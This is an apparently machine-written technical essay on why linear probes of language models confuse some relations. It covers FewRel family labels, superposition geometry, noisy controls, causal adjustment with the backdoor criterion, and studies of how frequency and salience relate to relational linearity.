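FewRel offers many opportunities to confuse one relation with another. *Efficient Information Extraction in Few-Shot Relation Classification through Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) includes a sentence in which Fridolin Weber is someone's brother and the father of Mozart's wife, Constanze. A classifier asked about Mozart and Constanze has to ignore two of the three family ties. The paper's model also tends to get "spouse", "mother" and "child" wrong.

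Han, Cheng and Lu (2021), in *Exploring Task Difficulty for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, measured how much the competition matters. They used the same sixteen relations and gave each classifier one example sentence for each of three relations, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. The four earlier methods they tested did as follows:

| Relations to choose from | Accuracy of the four earlier methods | Accuracy of Han, Cheng and Lu's method |
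|---|---:|---:|
| Crosses, constellation, military rank | 94.6% to 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Three relations at random | 84.0% to 91.1% | 93.9% |
| Mother, child, spouse | 34.5% to 38.2% | 62.4% |

The earlier methods barely beat guessing when the only choices were family relations. The paper's own method did better, partly because it also used the name and description of each relation. None of these classifiers took its input from LLaMA or Qwen. The difficulty must therefore come at least partly from the sentences and the choice of labels, so an explanation based only on how large language models store facts would be incomplete.

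Popovič and Färber's results are close to what this kind of confusion would produce. If a probe always recognised a family sentence, never called anything else one, and picked one of the three family labels at random, it would have a precision and recall of 33% on each label, given equal numbers of sentences. The actual probe has a precision of 40% to 47% and a recall of 41% to 50%. But a probe that confuses "spouse" with "member of" and "main subject" could have the same scores.

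A confusion matrix would show which of these happened. It has a row for each true relation and a column for each label the probe can assign, and each cell records how often that combination occurred. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Decouple Relations*, found that "mother", "spouse" and "child" were the three relations that two earlier classifiers most easily confused with each other. (They translate the Wikidata code P40 as "Uncle-Nephew", but P40 is "child".) Part of their matrix for one of these classifiers, which had five relations to choose from and five examples of each, looks like this:

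| True relation | Labelled "mother" | Labelled "spouse" | Labelled "child" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mother | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| spouse | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| child | 11% | 11% | 78% |

Their matrices cover only these three relations, so they can't show how errors within the family compare with errors outside it. For the probe, we could make that comparison by using the full sixteen-by-sixteen matrix or by merging the three labels into one and recomputing precision. If the merged label's precision were close to 100%, the low precision for "mother" would come from trouble telling family relations apart and have little to do with the size of its answer set.

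Confusion within the family can't explain the whole pattern, however. Leaving out the three family relations changes the correlation between answer-set size and precision only from −0.89 to −0.91. The correlation between connectedness and precision weakens from −0.84 to −0.74, and the partial correlation with answer-set size held fixed goes from −0.34 to +0.03. The apparent contribution of connectedness beyond answer-set size therefore comes from three relations that are also easy to confuse with one another. The thirteen remaining relations were chosen after the results were known, so this comparison is more a reason to look at the confusion matrix than a finding.

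Repeating the analysis on a language model with random weights would test whether the pattern depends on anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues trained a probe on such a model and still got better-than-chance accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They recommend making this comparison for every result. If precision on a randomised LLaMA also fell as answer-set size rose, learned facts could not explain that part of the pattern.

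### Why adjusting for a poor proxy is not enough

With imperfect proxies, holding lexical similarity fixed often doesn't remove most of the influence of wording. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show why in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*.

Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rose with the temperature. Neither affected the other, but they correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. They then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. These ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature and the rest was noise. Adjusting for the ratings left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a false link between ice cream and deaths remained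 after the adjustment 92% of the time.

The formula for partial correlation shows where the remainder comes from. Suppose a confounder *z* fully explains the correlation between *x* and *y*, so that r(x,y) = r(x,z) × r(y,z). Measuring *z* with reliability α multiplies each of its correlations by √α. The numerator of the partial correlation then becomes

r(x,y) − √α × r(x,z) × √α × r(y,z) = (1 − α) × r(x,y)

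The numerator is zero when measurement is perfect (α = 1), but it is 60% of the raw correlation when reliability is 0.4. For example, if heat correlates at 0.7 with both sales and deaths, the raw correlation between sales and deaths is 0.49. With a reliability of 0.4, the formula then predicts a partial correlation of about 0.37, close to the 0.33 in the simulation.

More data makes false conclusions more likely, because the leftover correlation stays about the same while the interval around it shrinks. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 76% of the time when reliability was 0.4, and still 25% of the time when it was 0.8.

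The same formula can be run backwards for the probing data. Suppose that wording is the only reason answer-set size correlates with precision, and that lexical similarity is a noisy measure of the wording that matters. The reliability that would produce the observed correlations is

α = (0.823 × 0.836) / 0.894 = 0.77

Westfall and Yarkoni say that psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of around 0.8, and it would be surprising if a measure that gives half of the relations the same value were much more reliable than that. The corresponding figure for connectedness is 0.80. Both calculations are only rough guides, because they assume that the errors are random and unrelated to the other variables, and mirrored links and a floor at zero probably violate that assumption. But they mean that the −0.66 left for answer-set size after adjusting for lexical similarity could come entirely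 from wording that lexical similarity did not measure.

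## List the mechanisms that would produce the same correlations

Adjusting for noisy proxies can't single out one explanation, and it can't reveal an explanation that nobody has thought of. Before designing an experiment, a researcher therefore needs a list of the mechanisms that could have produced the correlations. It helps to write each one as a chain of causes that ends in low probe precision:

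```
Weak recognition:        generic relation --> model misses it in the text --> weak signal
Coexisting relations:    two relations link the entities --> model represents both --> two signals, one label
Overlapping directions:  two relations have similar directions --> their signals are hard to separate
Recurring words:         sentences share few words --> no verbal shortcut for the probe
Pretraining frequency:   model rarely read the facts --> it represents them poorly --> weak signal
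Confusable labels:       test includes similar relations --> same evidence fits several labels
```

Popovič and Färber discuss all of these except pretraining frequency and confusable labels.

### How each chain accounts for the pattern

Answer-set size does not appear in any of the six chains. In each of them, it correlates with precision because something else affects both.

For weak recognition, the common cause is a generic meaning, like that of "part of". Shrinking the answer set without changing the meaning would not improve the probe's results.

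For coexisting relations, the common cause may be that relations with large answer sets mostly link people or works, which often have several ties to each other. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several associations can be active at once when a model recalls an object. They measured how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, directly raised the score of each possible next word. Some heads extracted the same attributes of a subject whatever the prompt asked for. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one of these heads still raised the score of "basketball". Other heads raised the scores of many countries, and the correct country scored highest because the contributions added up.

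This makes coexisting relations plausible, since Popovič and Färber also probe the position just before the object. But Jordan's sport and his country are two different objects, and the chain requires two relations between the same two entities. Chughtai and colleagues did not test that case.

Popovič and Färber's superposition explanation combines overlapping directions with coexisting relations, but these are separate. Two relations could have similar directions even if no pair of entities ever had both relations.

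Recurring words and high pretraining frequency both tend to occur with small answer sets. A relation with a narrow topic, such as "constellation", has few possible objects, and its sentences tend to reuse the same vocabulary. Each object also appears in many facts. Orion probably appears as a constellation in pretraining data far more often than any one woman appears as someone's mother.

Which labels are easy to confuse depends on which relations are in the test. In an example from Han, Cheng and Lu, the sentences for "mother", "child" and "spouse" all describe somebody as a son. The "spouse" sentence says a man is the son of the figure skaters Don Fraser and Candace Jones, and the label applies to the parents. The sentence to be classified also calls a man the eldest son of two people. Its correct label is "mother" only because of the two names the question is about.

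Several mechanisms could produce the same error. In one of Popovič and Färber's examples, the sentence says that Bob Bourne "won the Stanley Cup four times as a centre", and the probe chose "sport" when the correct label was "position played". The two labels are close in meaning. "Stanley Cup" is also a phrase one would expect in sentences about sport, and the model's activations may have encoded Bourne's sport as well as his position.

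### Why easier guessing is not on the list

A small answer set makes it easier to guess an object, but it doesn't directly help Popovič and Färber's probe, which names relations. An LRE, which decodes objects, is faithful when its first token matches the model's, and *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) notes that repeated default answers can inflate this score. Suppose a model starts its answer with "University" for 80 out of 100 people when the prompt asks where they studied. A map that ignored the person and always returned "University" would be 80% faithful. Rohweder and colleagues report that "University" is the first token of most of the universities their model predicted. By contrast, a default answer would rarely be right for the CEO of a company. Hernandez and colleagues found that no linear method was more than 6% faithful for that relation, even though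 GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

Decoding objects and naming relations also draw on different information. Rohweder and colleagues predicted LRE faithfulness from a score that used no information about the relation (ρ = 0.74 across 28 relations). They take this to mean that decoding an object depends largely on what the subject's hidden state already contains. But the subject's state isn't enough to identify the relation in a sentence, because the same person may have a mother, a spouse and children.

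The seventh mechanism, recognisable objects, is the only one in which answer-set size itself affects probe precision, though indirectly. At the probe position, the model is about to write the object, so its activations may already identify it. If the same few objects keep coming up, the probe could learn to recognise them individually and infer the relation from them. This probably explains little of the existing pattern, because with five training sentences per relation, the training data would include at most five of the 88 constellations.

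### Superposition and cross-talk

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When the features were rare, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

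Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a hidden state *h* as a sum of feature directions *w*, each multiplied by the strength *f* of its feature, plus a remainder ξ. A linear readout for feature *i* takes the dot product of *h* with a readout direction *v*:

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ · ξ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is cross-talk from other features. Feature *j* adds cross-talk only if it is present and its direction overlaps with the readout for *i*.

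*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two problems that overlap can cause. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network must recognize that the other is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network must detect both. A probe that can output only one label will also omit one relation when two are present, even without cross-talk.

### The geometry of two relations

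A model with two relations, A and B, shows how coexisting relations differ from overlapping directions. Let u_A and u_B be their directions, each of length 1, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them. A sentence expresses A, and the model may also represent B with strength *s*:

h = u_A + s u_B + noise

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 in every direction. The probe computes the dot product of *h* with each direction and chooses the relation with the higher score. Without the noise, the scores are

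score of A = 1 + sc

score of B = c + s

and A leads by (1 + sc) − (c + s) = (1 − s)(1 − c). The noise in this difference has a standard deviation of σ times the length of u_A − u_B. The squared length is 1 + 1 − 2c, so the standard deviation is σ√(2(1 − c)). The probe makes an error when the noise outweighs A's lead, which happens with probability

P(error) = Φ( −(1 − s)(1 − c) / (σ√(2(1 − c))) ) = Φ( −(1 − s)√((1 − c)/2) / σ )

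where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

If only A is present, *s* is 0 and the error at right angles (c = 0) is Φ(−1.41), or about 8%. It rises to Φ(−0.63), or about 26%, at c = 0.8. If both relations are equally strong, *s* is 1 and each is equally likely to be chosen at any angle.

A separate yes-or-no probe for A can avoid this. To be unaffected by B, it must use only the part of u_A that is at right angles to u_B, which has length √(1 − c²). With the threshold halfway between 0 and that length,

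P(error) = Φ( −√(1 − c²) / (2σ) )

The results are:

| | Error at c = 0 | Error at c = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forced choice, only A present | 8% | 26% |
| Forced choice, B present at half strength | 24% | 38% |
| Forced choice, both equally strong | 50% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no probe for A, with or without B | 16% | 27% |

A forced choice that fails about a quarter of the time could therefore mean that the directions overlap heavily and only one relation is present (26%), or that they are at right angles and a second relation is present at half strength (24%). Yes-or-no probes distinguish these cases, with an error of 27% for the first and 16% for the second. When both relations are present at right angles, a pair of such probes detects both about 71% of the time (0.84 × 0.84).

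### What the geometry means for the superposition explanation

Popovič and Färber suggest that a model may still be able to choose the right object when a linear probe fails. The simple geometry alone doesn't support this. With one relation present and equal random noise in every direction, comparing the two scores is the best possible rule, so later layers that relied on the same state would make just as many errors. To do better than the probe, the model must either get information from elsewhere, such as other token positions, or use a nonlinear rule to remove interference.

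In Shi and colleagues' example of removable interference, two rare features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension as *h* = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. A nonlinear rule that reads a positive *h* as the first feature and a negative *h* as the second is wrong only when both are present, because *h* is then 0. A low linear probe score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. Comparing linear with nonlinear probes is one way to look for this kind of interference.

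*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that toy models seem to avoid overlap between features that often occur together and tolerate it between features that rarely do. If language models behave the same way, relations that often hold between the same two entities should have fairly separate directions. This would count against the superposition explanation, which needs relations that both coexist and overlap.

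A shortage of dimensions would not explain a large overlap either. The cosine between two random directions in *m* dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3.1 8B's residual stream. Even in the 128 dimensions that one of its attention heads can write to, it is about 0.09. A cosine of 0.8 between "mother" and "child" would more likely come from what the two relations share.

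### Why a shared prediction favours no one

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a piece of evidence *E* for one hypothesis over another:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio. It says how much more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂.

Suppose a researcher considers recurring words and overlapping directions equally likely explanations, and thinks that either would produce a correlation like the observed one 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the odds stay even. If both hypotheses predict the two other correlations equally well, those also have likelihood ratios of 1 and don't change the odds.

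The correlation is strong evidence against chance. Sixteen unrelated pairs of ranks would give a ρ as extreme as −0.89 less than once in 10,000 tries, so the likelihood ratio against chance is at least 8,000. Researchers can easily mistake this for evidence of their favourite mechanism, especially if chance is the only alternative they test.

Suppose the researcher rewords the "constellation" sentences so that they no longer share vocabulary, and precision stays the same. If this result has a probability of 0.9 under the overlapping-directions explanation and 0.1 under the recurring-words explanation, the likelihood ratio is 9. If these are the only two possible explanations, the probability of overlapping directions rises from 50% to 90%.

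Several mechanisms may contribute at once. Even if recurring words aren't the whole explanation, they could still account for a few points of precision, so the size of a change matters as well as its direction.

### Underdetermination and identifiability

When incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well, philosophers say the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. Joshi and colleagues recommend describing all the remaining explanations and asking what further evidence would narrow them down.

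An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be computed exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart using the available interactions with the model. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Estimating it then shows which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

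We can't determine from these correlations how much the precision for "mother" would rise if the model represented only one relation for each pair. It would rise a lot under the coexisting-relations hypothesis and not at all under the recurring-words hypothesis, and both fit the correlations. The correlations do support the more modest claim that the probe identifies "constellation" more reliably than "mother" on these sentences, because that is true under every mechanism on the list.

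Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. More weighing wouldn't help tell them apart. Similarly, more relations in which answer-set size and connectedness rise together wouldn't help separate those two properties. They also note that if sentiment and topic always change together in text data, a method can recover their joint variation but can't separate them.

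### Drawing a conclusion before the experiment

Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. It is always a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but it justifies a conclusion only if the existing evidence is much more probable under one explanation than under its serious rivals. Being elegant or connecting the result to a well-known theory doesn't justify accepting a hypothesis.

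Confusable labels come close to meeting this standard for the family relations. In Han, Cheng and Lu's test on "mother", "child" and "spouse", two of the four methods that barely beat guessing, Proto-HATT and MLMAN, encode sentences with a convolutional network instead of a pretrained language model. The geometry of LLaMA's residual stream and the facts in its pretraining data therefore can't explain those two failures, but confusable labels can. Even without a new experiment, it is reasonable to conclude that confusable labels probably account for some of the low precision on family relations.

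The same evidence does little to explain why "part of" has equally low precision, or why "sport" scores more than 20 points below "constellation", so the mechanism behind each result is still undetermined.

### Choosing the next experiment

The physicist John Platt proposed a method for such cases, which he called strong inference. As *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* summarises it, a researcher devises alternative hypotheses, designs and carries out a crucial experiment that will exclude at least one of them, and then repeats these steps with the hypotheses that are left.

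We can use this to choose the experiment that should leave the fewest candidate mechanisms. Suppose all seven mechanisms are equally likely, exactly one is correct, and every result is clear. If one mechanism would produce one result and the other six would produce another, the experiment leaves an average of (1 × 1 + 6 × 6)/7, or about 5.3 candidates. If the mechanisms are split two and five, the average is (2 × 2 + 5 × 5)/7, or about 4.1. The second experiment is better, unless it requires far more resources or its result is harder to interpret.

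To work out what each mechanism predicts, one has to specify the manipulations fairly exactly:

- Rewording can take two forms. Varying the vocabulary of the "constellation" sentences removes a verbal shortcut. Rewriting the "mother" sentences to say outright who is whose mother, in many different phrasings, makes the relation easier to recognise without adding a shortcut.
- Shrinking the answer set means using only ten mothers, each with many children. These mothers should be no more famous than the others, or pretraining frequency will change too.
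- A second link could be a mother who also manages her son's career, in a sentence that mentions only the family tie.
- Yes-or-no probes need new labels. FewRel gives each sentence a single relation, so a probe that correctly detected a second one would count as wrong. The comparison should also be with yes-or-no probes for relations such as "constellation", because error rates for yes-or-no answers and forced choices are not on the same scale.
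- Changing pretraining frequency means training copies of a model on text that repeats the chosen facts more or less often.
- Removing a direction here means deleting the "child" direction from the activations and then using an unchanged yes-or-no probe that reads along the whole "mother" direction, u_A. (A probe that uses only the part at right angles to "child" would be unaffected, because it already ignores what the deletion removes.) In the two-relation geometry, the deletion leaves the signal along u_A intact at c = 0 but reduces it from 1 to 1 − c², or 0.36, at c = 0.8.

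The table shows how each manipulation should affect the probe's performance if a single mechanism is responsible. A dash means little or no change, which a researcher can establish only with enough data to rule out a sizeable effect.

| Manipulation | Weak recognition | Coexisting relations | Overlapping directions | Recurring words | Pretraining frequency | Confusable labels | Recognisable objects |
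|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the vocabulary of "constellation" sentences | – | – | – | worse | – | – | – |
| State the relation outright in "mother" sentences | better | – | – | – | – | better | – |
| Shrink the answer set to ten mothers | – | – | – | – | – | – | better |
| Add a second link between mother and child | – | worse | – | – | – | – | – |
| Use yes-or-no probes | – | better | – | – | – | – | – |
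| Repeat the "mother" facts more often in pretraining | – | – | – | – | better | – | – |
| Remove the "child" direction | – | – | worse | – | – | worse | – |

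## Adjust for confounds in existing data

Some of these manipulations take a lot of compute, especially those that require new pretraining. An analyst can sometimes partly adjust for confounds using existing data, by comparing cases that differ in the suspected cause but match on everything else that could explain the outcome. The partial correlations above did this with a formula, but the analyst must still choose which variables to hold fixed, and holding the wrong one fixed can create a correlation that wasn't there. To choose, the analyst needs a causal graph based on what they know about how the data arose.

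### The backdoor criterion

Here is a simplified graph for the probing data, with three of the seven mechanisms:

```
topic --> answer-set size --> recognisable objects --> probe precision
topic --> wording --> probe precision
topic --> pretraining frequency --> strength of the signal --> probe precision
```

Suppose we want to know how much answer-set size affects precision. The first line shows that effect. Two backdoor paths, which start with an arrow pointing into answer-set size, also connect it to precision. Both go back to the topic, then one goes through wording and the other through frequency.

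Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain which variables block such paths. Holding *Z* fixed blocks a path if *Z* is a link in a chain (A → Z → B) or a common cause (A ← Z → B). If *Z* is a common effect (A → Z ← B), the path is already blocked, and holding *Z* fixed opens it. A set of variables satisfies the backdoor criterion if it blocks every backdoor path and contains no effect of the cause under study. In the graph above, topic alone satisfies the criterion, and so do wording and frequency together.

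Given such a set *Z*, the adjustment formula gives the effect of an intervention from observational data:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Suppose an analyst has 200 relations, half of them about people, and counts how often a probe does well:

| | Large answer set | Small answer set |
|---|---:|---:|
| About people | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Other topics | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
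| All relations | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The raw difference is 40 points. The formula weights each topic by its share of all relations, so it gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% for large answer sets and 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65% for small ones. If topic is the only confounder, answer-set size accounts for 10 points of the difference and topic for the other 30.

The formula needs data in every cell, but two cells contain none of the sixteen real relations, so it cannot adjust for connectedness.

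### Controls that add bias

It is tempting to adjust for everything available, but some controls make the estimate worse. In the graph above, recognisable objects are a mediator, so adjusting for them would hide the very effect in question. (It is the right adjustment for someone who wants to know whether answer-set size has any *other* effect.)

Common effects are harder to spot. Cinelli and colleagues give the birth-weight paradox as an example. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, they die less often. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight. If a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

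Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they analyse only the facts a model answers correctly. A rare fact gets into that sample only if something else made it easy to learn, so rarity and ease go together there even if they are unrelated among facts in general. The bias can be large. Suppose *X* has no effect on *Y*, but *X* and a hidden variable *U* both affect *Z*, and *U* also affects *Y*. If all three effects have a standardised strength of 0.6, adjusting for *Z* gives *X* an apparent effect of

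−(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.34

Adjusting only for variables that were determined before the cause does not guarantee an unbiased estimate either (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, 2024). Such a variable may be a common effect of two hidden causes. It may also influence only *X*, and then holding it fixed removes harmless variation in *X*, so a larger share of the remaining variation comes from hidden confounders. In a linear model, adjusting for a variable with an effect of 0.8 on *X* would increase an existing bias of 0.2 to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8²), or 0.56.

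For the probing data, the number of attention heads that carry the signal is a bad control. It probably depends on both the strength of the signal and how recognisable the objects are, so adjusting for it would partly block the effect of answer-set size and partly open a non-causal path.

### An early application to factual predictions

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used the backdoor criterion to ask whether models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks, rely on shortcuts. To complete "Barack Obama was born in", for example, a model might choose the place that appears most often with his name, choose the object that appears most often with the phrase "was born in", or repeat a memorised sentence.

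Retraining the models on altered text was impractical, so Elazar and colleagues drew a graph from facts through the training text to the prediction, and used it to derive a set of controls for each shortcut. For the first shortcut, the only control was the number of sentences that mention both the subject and the object, grouped into five bins. They then paired the object that appears most often with each subject with the next most frequent one. For example, Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google.

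Apple is also the correct answer to who makes Safari, so a model that simply knows the fact would appear to use the shortcut. To address this, the study added 194 "anti-patterns", such as "Safari was sold to", which call for the same type of object but probably a different one.

For BERT-base, co-occurring most often with the subject made an object an estimated 18.5 percentage points more likely to be predicted. The estimated effect was 12.4 points for the phrase shortcut and 3.0 points for memorised sentences. The first estimate is more credible because the effect was less than half a point both in models with random weights and in a hypothetical model that always answers correctly.

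But some anti-patterns just negate the original phrase, as in "Paris is not the capital of". A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France but fails to process the "not" will answer "France" and seem to be following co-occurrence. The relations "capital of" and "continent" both have anti-patterns of this kind, and their estimated effects were 58 and 51 points, so some of the effect may come from trouble with negation. The results also depend on the model. In a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves, the phrase shortcut was stronger, at 16.6 points against 5.8.

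All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the graph includes every common cause. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, and they leave it to future work to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the results.

### Does frequency make relations linear?

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked at training data to explain why LREs work for some relations and not others. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Their outcome was LRE *causality*, how often an edit calculated from the LRE makes the model switch to another subject's answer, such as saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The name refers to the effect of the edit, not to any effect of frequency.

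The correlation with LRE causality was 0.82 for subject-object co-occurrence, 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred more than about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's.

The OLMo models also have saved checkpoints, and Merullo and colleagues tested eight of them, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Comparing checkpoints is a little like a natural experiment, because a relation's meaning and test questions stay the same while its co-occurrence count rises. Frequent relations already had good LREs at the earliest checkpoints, so those LREs can't be the result of later training.

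But the relations that were common early in training were presumably also common later. If country relations are easy to learn for some reason other than frequency, they would still become linear early and appear to have crossed a frequency threshold. A relation that was rare in the first half of training and common in the second would make a better natural experiment. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require pretraining models on altered data.

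Accuracy correlates with LRE causality at 0.74, but it would be a doubtful control here because it could be a step between frequency and linearity, or a result of linearity. The order in which accuracy and linearity develop doesn't settle which. For the food-from-country relation, causality had reached 65% when accuracy was only 42%. For the relation between a star and its constellation, the final OLMo-7B was right 84% of the time with an LRE causality of only 44%.

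### Does salience?

Rohweder and colleagues offer a different explanation, salience, which is how readily the model associates the subject with the answer. They measure it with an "entity lens", built by putting names of one type, such as countries, into the prompt "{} is known for" and averaging the Jacobians from the name's hidden state to the output. Applying this average to a new country's state ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the lens score depends on how high the model's answer to the real question ranks. A score of −1 means a median rank of about 10, and −4 means about 10,000. The lens score is the relation-free score mentioned earlier, which correlates with LRE faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations.

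The obvious suspect for a confounder is the number of subjects per answer, *k*, which ranges from 1.0 for mothers to 189 for the continents of landmarks. With few possible answers, a good guess is easy. But *k* correlates with faithfulness at only 0.355 and with the lens score at 0.086. Holding it fixed gives

(0.7355 − 0.086 × 0.355) / √[(1 − 0.086²) × (1 − 0.355²)] = 0.757

The correlation goes up because *k* is almost unrelated to the lens score, so removing *k* mainly removes variation in faithfulness that the lens couldn't have predicted. Removing answer frequency as well gives a correlation of 0.78.

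This is why Rohweder and colleagues call *k* a true source of deviation and not merely a confound. Grouping their published figures by *k* shows the difference (the averages and correlations are new calculations):

| Subjects per answer | Relations | Mean lens score | Mean faithfulness | Correlation within the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 8 | −2.70 | 46% | 0.99 |
| 1.1 to 9.5 | 12 | −2.67 | 71% | 0.56 |
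| 11.7 to 189.4 | 8 | −2.35 | 77% | 0.83 |

The lens scores are similar in all three groups, but faithfulness is much higher where many subjects share an answer. The lens does about equally badly for an athlete's position (*k* = 68, score −3.64) and a person's father (*k* = 1, score −3.71), but faithfulness is 61% for position and 7% for father. So *k* seems to shift faithfulness up or down, while the lens still predicts much of the order within each group. The groups are small, and the first one compares countries with people and companies, which may differ in many other ways.

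*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that one-to-one relations are *more* linear. It measures linearity by the error of a linear approximation, which doesn't reward guessing among a few answers. The type of relation also confounds the comparison, because the one-to-one relations are grammatical, such as forming a plural, while the others concern word meanings and facts about the world.

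### How far the salience result holds

Dropping any one type of subject, such as people, leaves the correlation between 0.70 and 0.80. Across seven models, it ranges from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.74 for OLMo-3-7B. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 with the original prompt and rose to 0.66 when the researchers added a line break before the prompt. They had a technical reason for the change, since activations at the first position were abnormally large, but they looked for a problem because the correlation was low. The 0.66 is therefore weaker evidence than a result from a prompt fixed in advance.

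A more basic worry is that the lens and the LRE could agree because they are similar instruments. Both are averages of Jacobians from the same model, applied to the same subjects. Rohweder and colleagues also measured salience without this overlap, by letting the model write freely about each subject and recording how often the correct object came up. Across the 14 relations with this measure, a new calculation from their tables gives a correlation with faithfulness of 0.70 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.90). The similarity between the lens and the LRE therefore probably doesn't fully explain their agreement.

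Pretraining frequency is still a possible confounder. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for "answer frequency", but they measured it as the probability the model gives a token after generic prompts instead of counting training text. Their counts of training text correlate with faithfulness, at 0.57 for objects, 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.14 for subjects. They don't report the lens correlation with these counts held fixed.

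For a single confounder to explain the whole correlation, its correlations with the lens score and with faithfulness must multiply to about 0.74, which requires 0.86 with each if they are equal. Even if object frequency correlated perfectly with the lens score, the product would be only 0.57, so frequency as counted can't explain the whole correlation. Better counts might explain more of it, since these matched names literally and ignored aliases.

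### Faults that adjustment can't repair

Adjusting for confounds assumes that the outcome measures the same thing for every relation. Two relations about presidents' birth and election years initially had a faithfulness of 1.000 because the tokenizer splits off the space before a number, so the model and the LRE both predicted only the space. Leaving these two uncorrected among the 28 relations would have lowered the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

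Shared first tokens, such as "University", cause a similar problem. In 6 of the 47 relations in the original dataset, more than a quarter of the objects share their first token with another object. The share is 61% for mothers and 45% for universities. For universities, *k* is only 1.3, but the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. The number of subjects per *first token* is therefore much higher than *k*, and adjusting for *k* does not correct for it.

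The model also associates some names with something other than the intended subject. The top token for the actor Rolf Thommessen was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned words about machining, since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. A low score for such a subject is weak evidence about whether the model represents the relation linearly. A better test would first check which entity the model associates with the name, and would score complete answers.

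### Seventy relations with new labels

If linear structure matters, it should help a model learn something new. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tested this by giving the answers of 70 known relations arbitrary labels. For one relation, every place in Europe gets the label "crab" and every place in Asia gets "zebra". Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should output "crab" for Munich only if it uses its existing knowledge of where the two cities are.

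Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's hidden state. This score correlated with success on the new labels at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. They considered four possible confounders:

| Held fixed | Correlation across the eleven models |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Accuracy on the original relation | 0.79 to 0.86 |
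| Number of answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Number of subjects in fine-tuning | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Frequency of the subjects in text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| All four | 0.70 to 0.82 |

The number of answers is a clear confounder, because fewer options make both the probe's and the model's tasks easier. It is less clear whether accuracy is a confounder. If linear structure makes facts easier to recall, and easy recall helps with the new labels, then accuracy is a mediator and holding it fixed understates the total effect. Accuracy could also be a common effect of linear structure and some hidden advantage, in which case holding it fixed introduces a bias whose direction is unclear.

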